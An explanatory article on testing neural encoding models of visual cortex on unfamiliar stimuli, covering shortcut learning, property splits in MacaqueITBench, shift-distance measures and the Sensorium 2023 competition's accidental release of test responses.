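# Testing neural response models on stimuli unlike their training data

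## How neural responses are predicted, and what unfamiliar stimuli test

A neural predictive model, or encoding model, predicts how a neuron or brain region will respond to a stimulus such as an image, a film or a sound. Researchers fit the model to recordings from an animal or a person who is watching or listening, then score it on stimuli not used in the fitting. These usually come from the same source as the fitting stimuli, such as other photographs from the same collection or other minutes of film. An out-of-distribution test scores the model on a different kind of stimulus, such as moving stripes for a model fitted only to natural film.

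According to Ren and Bashivan (2024), in *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, a model of a neuron should match its responses under any experimental condition, including conditions absent from the data used to build the model. Such a model could also simulate experiments that there isn't enough recording time to run. Much of vision science uses parametric stimuli, which are artificial patterns defined by a few numbers, such as gratings (parallel stripes with a set width, direction and speed), and a computer can run a model on any number of them. But Sinz, Ecker and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Stimulus domain transfer in recurrent models for large scale cortical population prediction* that these simulations often need a model that generalises to stimulus statistics it was not trained on. Models that stand in for particular recorded neurons in this way are called digital twins.

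A hypothetical neuron might respond to the density of edges in its part of the visual field but not to contrast, the difference between light and dark. In natural films, the two tend to rise together. Sunlit foliage has many edges and strong contrast, while fog has little of either. A model could therefore predict the neuron's responses well from contrast alone, even on new natural films. But it would fail on gratings if an experimenter paired wide stripes with high contrast and fine stripes with low contrast, because edge density would no longer rise with contrast.

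### What the recordings contain

Neurons signal with spikes, electrical pulses about a millisecond long, which a nearby electrode can detect. In *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capabilities of DNN-based Encoding Models* (2024), Madan, Xiao and colleagues implanted electrode arrays in seven macaque monkeys, mostly in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the pathway for recognising objects. They filtered the voltage and counted each crossing of a threshold as a spike. One electrode may detect spikes from several cells, so the count may come from a small cluster rather than a single neuron. The response to an image is then reduced to one number. Ren and Bashivan reused published recordings from V4, a middle stage of the same pathway, and took the spike count between 70 and 170 milliseconds after the image appeared.

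Calcium imaging records many more neurons, but with coarser timing. When a neuron fires, calcium enters it and makes a fluorescent indicator glow, which a microscope films. *Retrospective for the Dynamic Sensorium Competition* (Turishcheva, Fahey and colleagues, 2024) describes Sensorium 2023, a public contest built on calcium imaging data. The recordings cover 78,853 neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1, the first cortical stage of vision) of ten mice, with eight samples a second.

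Functional MRI needs no surgery, so it suits human volunteers. It measures blood oxygenation in voxels, small blocks of tissue that each hold a great many neurons. The blood signal lags behind the stimulus. Gallant Lab's *Overview of the Voxelwise Encoding Model (VEM) framework* accounts for this by copying each stimulus feature at several delays and fitting the best combination for each voxel.

If an experimenter shows a mouse the same clip twice, its neurons will respond differently each time. Some of the difference comes from randomness in the firing and noise in the instrument. Some comes from changes in the mouse, which may start to run, widen its pupils, or move its eyes so that the picture lands elsewhere on the retina. Modellers can use measurements of these changes as extra input, and the Sensorium organisers released running speed, pupil size and pupil position alongside the films.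 These inputs improve predictions slightly. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy fell by 2.3% when they removed the part of their mouse model that corrects for gaze, and by 2.8% when they removed the part that handles running and pupil size. The remaining variation can't be predicted from the inputs, so even a perfect model falls short of a correlation of 1 on single presentations. Averaging over repeats brings this limit closer to 1, and researchers call their estimate of it the noise ceiling.

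### Two ways to build a model

Most current models still follow one of two deep learning approaches that Cadena, Denfield and colleagues (2019) describe in *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images*. The modeller either trains a network directly on neural responses, or takes a network already trained for another task, such as naming objects in photographs, and maps its internal activity to the neurons' responses.

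Networks trained on neural data usually have two parts. The core, which all the neurons share, turns the stimulus into a stack of feature maps, each recording where in the picture some pattern occurs. Each neuron has its own readout, which combines those features into its predicted response. In *Neural system identification for large populations separating “what” and “where”*, Klindt, Ecker and colleagues (2017) explain the division with a thought experiment in which ten neurons compute the same function at ten different places in the visual field. A model fitted to one neuron can learn only from that neuron's data. A modeller who knows the ten positions can instead fit one shared function to ten times as much data. Real neurons are less uniform, but finding which location a neuron responds to and which features it uses is still much easier than learning its whole response function from scratch.

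Their readout makes the split explicit. Write $c_{ijk}$ for the value of feature $k$ at position $(i,j)$. The predicted response of neuron $n$ is

$$\hat r_n=\sum_{i,j,k} c_{ijk}\, m_{ijn}\, w_{kn}$$

where the mask $m$ gives the neuron's location and the weights $w$ give its preferred features. A penalty pushes most entries of both towards zero. With a 32 by 32 grid and four features, this takes 1,028 numbers per neuron, against 4,096 if every feature had its own weight at every position. In a simulation with artificial neurons, ridge regression fitted cell by cell explained about 60% of the explainable variance from 4,000 samples, and a network that pooled ten neurons got there with less than a quarter of the data.

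*Generalization in data-driven models of primary visual cortex* tests whether a shared core carries over from one animal to another. Wang and colleagues did this on a large scale by training one core on more than 900 minutes of responses to film from eight mice, freezing it, and fitting only the remaining parts to new mice. These models needed less than 30 minutes of film per new mouse to exceed a normalised correlation of 0.65 on new films, while models trained from scratch needed more than 60. More recent models also use more kinds of input. *OmniMouse* (2026), for example, can predict a neuron's activity from that of other neurons as well as from the film and the animal's behaviour.

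The pretrained route needs far fewer neural data, because only the mapping has to be fitted. The modeller runs each stimulus through the frozen network, records the activity of the units in one layer as a feature vector $\phi(s)$, and looks for weights $w$ that predict the neuron's response $r$ from it. There are often more units than stimuli, so ordinary least squares would fit noise. Ridge regression adds a charge for large weights:

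$$\min_w \sum_i \left(r_i - w\cdot\phi(s_i)\right)^2 + \alpha\lVert w\rVert^2$$

A larger $\alpha$ gives smaller weights, so the model fits the training data less closely. Noisy recordings tend to need a larger $\alpha$, so *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026) tries 21 values and picks one for each neuron or voxel. Other regularised regressions serve the same purpose. Ren and Bashivan first compressed each layer's activity, using directions of variation computed from 1,000 photographs, and then fitted a regression limited to 25 components. For most of their analyses, they used the network layer that best predicted each recording site's responses to natural images.

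Suppose we fit the invented neuron's responses with ridge regression, and two of the features, contrast and edge density, are perfectly correlated throughout the films. Any split of the weight between them fits equally well, but the penalty on squared weights is smallest when the split is even. The fitted model therefore gives half the weight to a feature that doesn't drive the neuron, even though the feature that does is also in the model.

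### Tests inside and outside the training distribution

Modellers divide their recordings into training, validation and test sets. They fit the weights on the training set and use the validation set to make the remaining choices, such as the value of $\alpha$ or when to stop training. Klindt and colleagues set aside a fifth of their training data for validation. They cut the learning rate when the validation error had not improved for 300 consecutive steps, and ended training the second time it stalled. Because these choices adapt the model to the validation set, its score there is no longer a fair measure of its performance. Modellers therefore score the final model on the test set, which they have not used until then.

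The kind of test depends on where its stimuli come from. Let $P(s)$ be the stimulus distribution, or how often each stimulus $s$ occurs, and let $P(r\mid s)$ be the response rule, or the probability of each response $r$ given the stimulus. An in-distribution test draws new stimuli from the training distribution $P_{\text{train}}(s)$, while an out-of-distribution test draws them from a different $P_{\text{test}}(s)$. Statisticians call a change in $P(s)$ covariate shift if $P(r\mid s)$ stays the same, and Madan and colleagues define the term the same way for neural recordings.

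The notation also shows why a shortcut survives training. Fitting a model $f$ by squared error minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P_{\text{train}}}\,\mathbb{E}_{r\sim P(r\mid s)}\left[(r-f(s))^2\right]$$

in which each stimulus counts in proportion to how often it occurs. Fine, faint stripes almost never occur in natural film, so a wrong prediction for them costs the model next to nothing. In the invented case the arithmetic is simple. Give contrast and edge density the same spread, ignore noise, and let the films tie the two together perfectly while the gratings vary them independently:

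| What the model tracks | Correlation with the neuron on new films | Correlation on gratings |
|---|---|---|
| Edge density | 1 | 1 |
| Contrast | 1 | 0 |
| Equal parts of both | 1 | 0.71 |

No amount of new film would separate these models. Real models are harder to interpret, but the same caution applies. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) notes that models with similar scores need not capture the same aspects of the neural responses.

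*VIBE* (2025) reports both tests for a baseline ridge regression that predicted human fMRI responses to films. Its correlation was 0.2033 on the in-distribution set and 0.090 on films outside the training distribution. The noise in the two sets may differ, so the drop may not be entirely due to the model.

A pretrained network and the regression that maps its features to neural responses are trained on different stimuli, so a stimulus can be unfamiliar to one but not the other. Madan and colleagues hold back the highest-contrast photographs from the regression, but the million or more photographs used to train a network almost certainly included similar ones. The abstract computer-generated patterns in Ren and Bashivan's test were probably unfamiliar to both. A failure on the photographs therefore points more towards the mapping, while a failure on the patterns could just as well come from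 the network's features.

Covariate shift assumes that a neuron's response rule stays the same when the stimuli change. This can be false, because neurons adapt. After a period of strong contrast, for instance, a cell may respond less to the same pattern. *Spatial Adaptation of Primate Retinal Ganglion Cells Between Artificial and Natural Stimuli* (Vystrčilová, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for retinal ganglion cells, which carry signals from the eye to the brain. Whether the rule has changed depends partly on how the stimulus is defined. Adaptation alters $P(r\mid s)$ if $s$ is a single frame, but the same rule may hold throughout if $s$ includes the past several minutes. A fixed nonlinear rule can also look like a changing one. *Context-dependent selectivity to natural images in the retina* found that what ganglion cells respond to depends on the image being shown, and that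 a convolutional network with fixed weights could account for this.

### Three kinds of overfitting

In the textbook sense, overfitting means fitting a model too closely to its training examples. A flexible model matches chance events in the recording that do not recur, such as a burst of spikes that happened to coincide with one frame. Testing the model on new films from the same source exposes this, because the chance events differ while everything else stays similar. Regularisation, early stopping and more data all reduce overfitting.

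The contrast shortcut is overfitting to the training distribution. The link between contrast and edges holds in every natural film, so a model that uses it will score well on an in-distribution test. Only stimuli that break the link can expose the error. More film helps to the extent that the link is imperfect, because the shortcut fails on the occasional frame with many faint edges. That may be part of why models fitted only to natural film improve on artificial stimuli as the film gets longer. The models that Wang and colleagues trained from scratch on individual mice needed over an hour of film to reach a normalised correlation of 0.55 on drifting Gabor patterns, which resemble small patches of grating.

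Ren and Bashivan's results look much like the invented case. Their model predicted responses with a correlation above 0.6 at 85% of recording sites for natural images, but at only 38% for synthetic patterns. When they fitted the regression to the synthetic patterns instead, the model predicted responses to those patterns better but hardly transferred to natural images. So the network's features could support fairly good predictions of responses to either kind of image, but the weights fitted to one kind did not work well for the other. Either a shortcut or a change in the neurons' response rule would produce this pattern, and the two can't be distinguished from the scores alone.

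Overfitting to a public leaderboard happens more across a field than within a single model. If a hundred equally accurate versions of the contrast model are scored on the same few minutes of test film, one will come out ahead by luck, and its makers will keep it, adjust it and submit again. The scores thus reveal information about the hidden responses, even though nobody has seen them. In *The Dynamic Sensorium competition for predicting large-scale mouse visual cortex activity*, Turishcheva, Fahey and colleagues (2023) guarded against this with two test sets. Teams could submit up to once a day and see their score on a live set, while the organisers withheld the scores on a final set until submissions had closed. An advantage that came from luck on the live set should disappear on the final set.

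One test set can be harder than the other, so a lower final score doesn't by itself prove overfitting. For the baseline models that the organisers published when they announced the contest, each model's correlation scores on the live and final natural films differed by up to 0.013. It would be stronger evidence of overfitting if a tuned model's score dropped more than an untuned model's.

A final test set of natural films would not reveal the contrast shortcut, because contrast and edges are linked in those films too. Teams that see their scores on gratings after every submission can also tune a model to those gratings while learning little about dots or noise patterns, so an out-of-distribution test needs hidden responses as much as any other test.

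## Choosing the stimuli to withhold and measuring the shift

An experimenter can get unfamiliar test stimuli by recording responses to new stimuli, or by splitting an existing dataset so that the test images differ from the training images. Splitting a dataset avoids the time with an animal or a scanner that new recordings require, but the test images can be no more unusual than the most unusual ones already in the dataset.

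### Five kinds of shift

The biggest shifts usually come from a new stimulus type. Sensorium 2023, for instance, tested models of mouse V1 on five types besides natural film. New types are often parametric, so an experimenter can vary the width of a grating's stripes while keeping its contrast fixed, and find the width at which the predictions go wrong. For *A 7T fMRI dataset of synthetic images for out-of-distribution modeling of vision*, Gifford, Cichy and colleagues (2026) showed 284 synthetic images to eight people who had already viewed a combined total of more than 70,000 natural scenes in the scanner. Of the synthetic images, 112 were spiral gratings that varied in orientation and stripe width. The researchers showed the set in a separate scan session, and one pass through it takes about 19 minutes at four seconds an image.

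A separate session brings changes unrelated to the images. The participants had new tasks and saw each image for two seconds instead of three. To measure the effect of changing sessions, Gifford and colleagues trained and tested models on natural scenes from different sessions. The in-distribution score fell by 6.5%, while the score on synthetic images changed by only 0.18%. Without this control, they would have attributed the whole drop to the synthetic images, when part of it came from the change of session. They therefore recommend separate sessions for training and for both kinds of test.

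*Personalized visual encoding model construction with small data* reports a harder test of models built from the same natural-scene recordings. The new dataset had different people, some different images, a weaker scanner and different scan settings. The models lost some accuracy, and we can't tell from the scores alone which of these changes was responsible.

Splitting the dataset by a measurable property avoids the problem. For example, the experimenter computes the contrast of every photograph, trains the model on those below a cut-off and tests it on the rest. The neurons, task and sessions stay the same. But the properties of natural photographs vary together. If the most vividly coloured photographs mostly show toys and fruit, a model may fail on them because of the objects rather than their colour. The split may also narrow the range of the responses, which lowers the correlation between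 predicted and measured responses even if the model is no worse.

Experimenters can also hold out object categories, for example by removing every guitar from the training set. The difficulty of the test then depends on which objects remain. A model trained without guitars may still do well on them if its training set included violins and banjos.

To synthesise a stimulus by optimisation, a program starts with noise or an ordinary picture and changes it step by step to raise some quantity, such as a neuron's recorded response, the response that a model predicts, or the disagreement between two models. Maximising disagreement finds errors efficiently, because at least one model is wrong wherever the two disagree. A model's score on these images is harder to interpret, because images chosen to expose errors make errors seem more common than they are. Images optimised against one model also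 put that model at a disadvantage in any comparison. When the program relies on a model's predictions, the experimenter has to fit the model first and then record from the same neurons again.

Withholding natural stimuli from another genre keeps the test realistic. *The Algonauts Project 2025 Challenge* (2025), a contest to predict human fMRI responses to films, chose its winners based only on unfamiliar films. But it is hard to control how the genres differ. A cartoon differs from a sitcom in colour, editing, speech and music at once, so a low score on cartoons has many possible explanations.

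| Kind of shift | Control over what changes | Realism | New recording | Ease of locating a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New stimulus type | High if the stimuli are parametric | Usually low | Yes | Good, if scores are broken down by type and parameter |
| Split by a property | Moderate, since other properties change too | High | No | Moderate |
| Held-out categories | Depends on how similar the remaining categories are | High | No | Moderate |
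| Optimised stimuli | High over the quantity, low over the appearance | Low | Yes, often after fitting a model | Finds errors readily, but they can be hard to describe |
| Another genre | Low | High | Yes | Poor |

The choice of test stimuli should depend on how the model will be used. A digital twin that will stand in for mouse neurons in experiments with gratings should be tested on gratings, whatever its score on unusual photographs. If no particular use is planned, a property split is a sensible first test, because any laboratory with a large image dataset can run one without making new recordings.

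### The splits in MacaqueITBench

Madan and colleagues built their benchmark from property splits. Its dataset, MacaqueITBench, contains responses from 640 electrodes to 8,233 different photographs of common objects, people and animals, which seven monkeys viewed over 109 sessions. In each session the monkey kept its gaze still while photographs appeared in random order for 83 milliseconds each, with gaps of 83 to 150 milliseconds. At this pace a few hundred images take about a minute, so the dataset could be large enough to train a model even with a quarter of its images withheld.

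The researchers computed five properties of every image: hue, saturation (how vivid the colours are), intensity (brightness), colour temperature (how reddish or bluish the image is) and contrast. For each property, they made three splits within each session.

| Hold-out | Test images | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| High | Above the 75th percentile | Extrapolate upwards |
| Low | Below the 25th percentile | Extrapolate downwards |
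| Middle | From the 42.5th to the 62.5th percentile | Interpolate between lower and higher values |

In a session with 1,000 images, the high-contrast split would train a model on the 750 images with the least contrast and test it on the other 250. The main text puts the upper limit of the middle band at 62.5, so the band holds only a fifth of the images. The supplement puts the limit at 67.5, which would make the band a quarter of the images, like the other hold-outs, but neither version is centred on the median.

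Five properties and three hold-outs give 15 splits per session, or 1,635 over all the sessions. For comparison, the researchers also held out a random quarter of each session's images as an in-distribution test. Holding out a quarter gives the models in the random split as many training images as those in the high and low splits, so a shortage of data can't explain why the models in the high and low splits do worse.

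The researchers used ridge regression to map the features of eight pretrained networks to each neuron's average response. The networks included ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, both trained to name the objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Others were trained on far more images, including CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions. The score was the squared correlation between predicted and recorded responses, divided by an estimate of the noise ceiling. They took the median score over the neurons in each session and averaged these medians over sessions.

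They report a generalisation ratio, which is the out-of-distribution score divided by the in-distribution score. A ratio of 1 means that the model scores as well on the unfamiliar images as on images like those in its training data.

### What the models lost

Every network lost accuracy on every high hold-out. The highest ratio was 0.66, for CLIP on the images with the highest colour temperature, and the lowest was 0.2, for the vision transformer on the most saturated images. ResNet-18 scored 0.33 on the images with the highest hue values. Ratios were also below 1 for the low and middle hold-outs and for features from intermediate layers of the networks. Madan and colleagues also report that the ranking of the models changed drastically from one shift to another.

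These ratios are lower than ratios of plain correlations would be, because the scores are squared correlations. If the noise ceilings are equal, a ratio of 0.2 means that the correlation fell to about 45% of its in-distribution value, and 0.66 means that it fell to about 81%. The worst result on colourful photographs is therefore roughly as bad as that of the fMRI baseline in *VIBE*, which kept about 44% of its correlation on a different kind of film.

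The losses on the middle hold-outs are the most puzzling, because a model that has learned from both duller and more vivid photographs should have little trouble with those in between. The middle images may evoke a narrower range of responses, which would lower the correlation even if the model's errors were no larger. If so, the same effect may explain some of the loss on the high and low hold-outs. Hue is usually measured as an angle on a colour circle, so its highest values sit next to its lowest. If Madan and colleagues measured it that way, their high hold-out for hue leaves training images on both sides and is closer to a test of interpolation.

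*DNN-based encoding models for the visual cortex fail to generalize* (Madan, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), an earlier conference abstract, allows a comparison with held-out categories. It used about 11,000 images from 49 sessions and a single network, ResNet-18. One split held out a random subset of categories, and the others held out the 15% of images with the highest hue, contrast or intensity.

| Held-out images | Generalisation ratio |
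|---|---|
| Random object categories | 0.84 |
| Highest hue | 0.46 |
| Highest contrast | 0.44 |
| Highest intensity | 0.2 |

The models predicted responses to unfamiliar objects much better than responses to unusually bright pictures, which is surprising at first because the inferior temporal cortex is known for its part in recognising objects. The researchers chose the withheld categories at random, which probably explains some of this. In the list published with MacaqueITBench, "wineglass" and "wineglassfull" are separate categories, and so are "coffeemug" and "beermug". With over 300 categories, withholding a random subset will nearly always leave close relatives in the training set. It also leaves the training set's range of brightness and contrast about as wide as before. Withholding every animal, or every vehicle, would be a harder test of generalisation to new objects, so 0.84 shouldn't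 be taken as the figure for new objects in general.

Ratios from different datasets are a poor guide to which shift is harder, because a ratio also depends on other details of the experiment. With ResNet-18, the hue ratio was 0.46 in the abstract and 0.33 in the later benchmark, even though the abstract used the more extreme cut-off. The images, the sessions and the size of the training set had all changed between the two publications.

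### Three measures of distance

To measure shifts such as "high saturation" and "new categories" on a common scale, researchers compute a distance between the feature vectors of the training and test images. These vectors usually come from a pretrained network. Let $x_1,\dots,x_N$ be the vectors of the training images and $y_1,\dots,y_n$ those of the test images. Madan and colleagues compared three such distances.

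Maximum mean discrepancy compares average similarities within and between the sets:

$$D_{\text{MMD}}^2=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}K(x_j,x_k)+\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}K(y_j,y_k)-\frac{2}{Nn}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{n}K(x_j,y_k)$$

The kernel $K$ measures how similar two vectors are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, which is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Suppose the average similarity is 0.6 among the training images, 0.7 among the test images and 0.5 between training and test images. Then $D_{\text{MMD}}^2 = 0.6 + 0.7 - 2\times 0.5 = 0.3$. If both sets came from the same distribution, all three averages would be about equal and $D_{\text{MMD}}^2$ would be near 0.

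It would not be exactly zero, because the first two sums include each image's similarity to itself, which is always 1. These terms make small sets look further apart than they are. In *Centered Kernel Distance*, Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) describe the same upward bias in a closely related distance between the responses of two neural systems. They correct it by leaving out every pair that compares a stimulus or neuron with itself. The same correction is worth making here whenever the test sets differ in size. The width of the Gaussian also needs to be chosen carefully, because if it is very narrow, no two different images count as similar and the measure can't distinguish a small shift from a large one.

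The measure that Madan and colleagues call covariate shift relies on a classifier, which learns to tell whether an image came from the training set or the test set. The easier this is, the larger the shift. Their preprint gives the formula as $2\times(0.5-a)$, where $a$ is the classifier's accuracy. But this has the wrong sign for a distance, since a classifier that separates the sets perfectly would give $-1$. Reversing the subtraction puts it right:

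$$D_{\text{Cov}}=2\times(a-0.5)$$

Now guessing gives 0, perfect separation gives 1, and an accuracy of 80% gives 0.6. The mistake would flip the sign of a rank correlation with this measure but not change its strength.

In a split of 75% to 25%, a classifier that labels every image "training" is right three times out of four, which would give a distance of 0.5 even if there were no shift. The experimenter should therefore give the classifier equal numbers of images from each set, or weight the two sets equally. The measure also stops growing once the classifier is perfect. A split at the 75th percentile of contrast can come close to that limit if the features encode contrast clearly, even though many test images look almost the same as training images just across the cut-off.

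The mean cosine distance to the closest training image asks how near each test image is to something the model has learned from:

$$D_{\text{CCD}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\min_{k}\left(1-\frac{y_j\cdot x_k}{\lVert y_j\rVert\,\lVert x_k\rVert}\right)$$

One measure of the shift is the average cosine distance from each test image to its closest training image. If three test images have smallest distances of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, the average is $(0.1+0.3+0.5)/3=0.3$. Three images at 0.3 each would give the same average, so the spread is worth checking too.

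This distance also falls when the training set grows, because a larger set is more likely to contain a close match. It does not depend on the length of the vectors, so it does not capture a shift that mainly makes the features stronger or weaker. For example, the vectors (1, 2) and (2, 4) point the same way, so their cosine distance is zero, although a linear readout with no constant term would predict twice the response for the second as for the first.

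### How well distance predicts accuracy

Madan and colleagues first tested the idea with purpose-built splits. In each session, they picked a random image as a seed and sorted the others by their cosine distance from it, using ResNet-18 features. They used the nearest 80% for training and an in-distribution test set, and discarded the next 10% to leave a gap. Images from the 90th to the 95th percentile became the near test set, and those beyond the 95th became the far test set. Accuracy was highest on the in-distribution set, lower on the near set, and lowest on the far set.

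They then computed the mean distance from test images to their closest training image for each test set in each session. This distance had a rank correlation with accuracy of −0.49 over these splits and −0.45 over the 15 property splits. Of the three measures, it predicted accuracy best.

Squaring these rank correlations gives the share of the variation in one ranking that the other accounts for, about 24% and 20%. The −0.49 comes from a favourable case, because the researchers used cosine distance both to build the splits and to measure them. The conference abstract reports a stronger relation of −0.76 and labels it $R^2$, but a squared correlation can't be negative. If it is an ordinary correlation, it would account for about 58% of the variation.

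Some of the remaining variation probably has little to do with the images. The correlations relate distance to the raw score, and some sessions will have neurons that are easier to predict whatever the test set. Dividing each score by the same session's in-distribution score would remove much of this variation. The 15 splits from one session also share the same neurons, so the 1,635 splits amount to far fewer independent observations.

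If a new set of images lies much further from the training set than any test set so far, the model will probably do worse on it, so the distance is a useful warning when planning an experiment. But it predicts performance too weakly to replace recording the neural responses.

### Which features to use

All three distances depend on the features used to compute them. With raw pixels, a photograph of a cup and the same photograph shifted slightly to the left can be far apart. A network trained to name objects will usually put them close together, which is closer to how neurons in the inferior temporal cortex respond. But such a network may also discard information that a neuron responds to. If its features do not encode a change in colour, for example, two images that differ only in that change get the same features, so the distance between them is zero and the model predicts the same response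 to both. If the neuron responds differently, the model is wrong and the distance does not reveal the error. Computing the distance with a second, unrelated set of features is an easy safeguard.

Gifford and colleagues measured distance between brain responses, so they did not have to choose a network. They used multidimensional scaling, which places each response as a point on a plane so that similar responses lie close together. For each of their eight classes of synthetic image, they computed the average distance on this plane to the responses to natural scenes. This distance had a rank correlation of −0.36 with the models' accuracy, weaker than the figures from MacaqueITBench. They also scored the models by identification, which uses a model to pick out which of 64 candidate images evoked a recorded response. Distance predicted failure better on this score, with the correct image further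 down the model's list for more distant classes (a rank correlation of 0.65).

Researchers can compute the distance between responses only after the recording is over, so it cannot help them choose stimuli. It also does not measure how much the stimuli differ. Two very different images may evoke the same response, giving a distance of zero, yet a model could easily get one of them wrong.

The same researchers used this plane to make an unfamiliar test set from natural scenes alone. They divided each person's responses into 15 clusters, took the cluster furthest from the rest, and chose the 284 images in it whose responses lay furthest from the other clusters. Accuracy was highest on ordinary natural scenes, lower on these outlying ones and lowest on synthetic images. When images are chosen by their recorded responses, some of those responses will be extreme only because of noise, which no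 model could predict. But the researchers found the same order when they split the images by a network's features instead, so this noise can't fully explain the result.

### Images that are unfamiliar to the pretrained network

Madan and colleagues acknowledge that the photographs they held out from the regression may well have been familiar to the networks. CLIP, which had trained on hundreds of millions of images, had the highest ratio in the main comparison, 0.66. This is weak evidence that broad training helps, because it is only one result and CLIP differs from the other networks in its training task as well as its data.

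In November 2026, Xiong and colleagues instead used the same MacaqueITBench photographs as the out-of-distribution set for convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. Many MacaqueITBench photographs show a single object on a white background, while ImageNet photographs tend to show whole scenes. The same images can therefore count as familiar in one study and unfamiliar in another, depending on which part of the model the researchers are considering.

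Their experiment measured how precisely one can estimate the similarity between two networks from a limited number of images and units. As the samples grew, the error shrank in much the same way for both sets of images, which is reassuring for anyone who compares networks on unfamiliar images. But the experiment doesn't show whether the networks' features are worse for these images, and it didn't involve predicting neural responses.

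Madan and colleagues suggest testing the features themselves with images from outside the networks' training data. These could be photographs with added noise or blur, or evolved images, which a program alters over many rounds to make a neuron respond more strongly. Because each degraded photograph has an intact original, an experimenter could show monkeys both versions and compare the model's errors on the same object in familiar and unfamiliar forms, using recordings from the same neurons in the same session.

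## Keeping the responses hidden: the Sensorium 2023 competition

The Sensorium 2023 organisers published their test stimuli but withheld the neurons' responses so entrants couldn't train on them. Entrants ran their models on the stimuli and uploaded the predictions to a website, which compared them with the hidden recordings. The main track scored models on new natural films, and the bonus track on five other types of stimulus. On the first day, however, the organisers released some of the responses by mistake, which changed what the bonus track measured.

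### What the mice saw

Turishcheva and colleagues recorded from about 7,900 neurons in each of ten mice. Each mouse stood on a treadmill with its head fixed and watched about two hours of greyscale clips, each lasting eight to eleven seconds. Half of the natural films came from cinema and half from Sports-1M, a collection of sports videos. Every mouse saw 360 film clips once and another 18 clips ten times.

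Wang and colleagues had already used the five unfamiliar types to test their mouse model. Turishcheva and colleagues changed some of the settings and prepared about a minute of each type per mouse.

| Type | What appears on the screen | What one set contains |
|---|---|---|
| Static natural images | A photograph for half a second, after a blank grey screen | 60 photographs |
| Drifting Gabors | A soft-edged patch of moving stripes in the centre | 8 directions, 3 stripe widths and 3 speeds |
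| Flashing Gaussian dots | One blurred black or white dot on grey for 0.3 seconds | 105 positions in each shade |
| Directional pink noise | A random texture, strongest in its coarse patterns, that drifts in one direction at a time | 6 sequences of 12 directions |
| Random dot motion | Many dots, of which all or half follow a common path | 8 paths, 2 speeds and 2 levels of agreement |

The photographs are the mildest change from the films, since they contain the same kinds of objects and edges and differ mainly in being still. The Gaussian dots are probably the most extreme, because they leave nearly all of the screen blank and a model has to predict each neuron's response without most of its usual input.

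Each mouse saw only three of the five types. This design saves recording time but makes the score for any one type depend on very few animals.

### The splits and the submission rules

The organisers divided each two-hour recording into four parts.

| Part | Stimuli | Times shown | Recording time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 60 minutes of natural film | Once | 60 minutes |
| Validation | 1 minute of natural film | Ten | 10 minutes |
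| Live test | 1 minute of natural film and 1 minute of one unfamiliar type | Ten | 20 minutes |
| Final test | 1 minute of natural film and 1 minute each of two other unfamiliar types | Ten | 30 minutes |

Showing each training clip only once fits more variety into an hour. The test clips were repeated because the organisers also wanted to score the models against each neuron's average response.

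Entrants received the training and validation responses for the five mice that counted towards the results. For the test parts, they received only the clips and the mouse's running speed, pupil size and eye position. They could make one submission a day from 12 June to 15 October 2023, and saw only their scores on the live test. After submissions closed, the organisers scored each team's best live-test entry on the final test. The winners then had to hand in their code for checking.

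The daily limit restricts how much a team can gain from luck. If a team submits equally good models whose scores vary independently by chance with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the best of six will beat the average by about $1.3\sigma$, and the best of 126, one for every day of the contest, by about $2.6\sigma$. Real submissions from one team resemble each other, so the gain would be smaller. The limit also makes it impractical to reconstruct the hidden responses by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score.

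Each team can enter only one model in the final test, so teams can't pick a winner there by the same kind of luck. The two tests also use different mice for each unfamiliar type of stimulus. For example, the live score for Gabors comes from one mouse and the final score from two others, so a team that somehow tuned its model to the first mouse's neurons would gain little in the final score.

According to *Data for the Sensorium2023 competition*, the guide that accompanies the recordings, the clips' file names are in random order and don't reveal when the mouse saw each clip. Without this precaution, an entrant could look up how active the neurons were just before and after a hidden clip. Because a mouse's alertness changes slowly, that activity would help predict the hidden responses without a better model of vision.

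### The accidental release

Turishcheva and colleagues originally announced a smaller competition, with recordings of more than 38,000 neurons from five mice. They released these recordings on the first day, but the files included the responses for both the live and the final tests. Because other people might already have downloaded those responses, the organisers declared the five recordings "pretraining data", left them public in full, and recorded five more mice. They withheld the test responses for the new mice, and only those mice counted towards the results.

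The repair took about ten more hours of recording, plus surgery and preparation for five animals. It restored a hidden test for the new neurons and gave entrants training data from twice as many mice. But a quarter of each original recording consists of responses to the unfamiliar stimulus types, so entrants could now download 150 minutes of neural responses to types that were supposed to be absent from training.

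Entrants also had public recordings of other mice responding to some of the exact patterns in the hidden test, because the organisers showed the same Gabors and the same Gaussian dots, in varying order, to every mouse that saw those stimulus types.

The natural films had a similar problem. The organisers prepared five sets of films and showed each set to two mice. Because there were an odd number of original mice (five), at least one set must have gone to both an original mouse and a new one. Ruslan Baikulov, who built the winning model, found duplicate films in the old and new recordings. Random validation splits gave overly optimistic scores, so he kept all copies of a film in the same split.

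The previous year's contest, which used photographs, had stronger protection on this point. Willeke, Fahey and colleagues (2023) explain in *Retrospective on the SENSORIUM 2022 competition* that the images in its live test also appeared in five public recordings, but those in its final test appeared only in the two withheld ones. Entrants therefore had no responses from any animal to the images that decided the winner. To keep that protection after the accident, the 2023 organisers would have needed new films as well as new mice.

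### Which entrants trained on the unfamiliar types

Entrants were apparently free to use the public responses. The organisers had promised only not to release the scoring neurons' responses to unfamiliar stimulus types. They later reported that ViV1T, the third-placed model, had trained on "all labeled data" from the original mice, and they let its result stand.

In the code for that model, *ViV1T* (Li, De Wulf and colleagues, 2024) gives a training command with a setting for all ten mice "with all tiers from the 5 original mice". Tiers label each clip as training, validation or test, so the setting includes the original mice's responses to the unfamiliar stimulus types.

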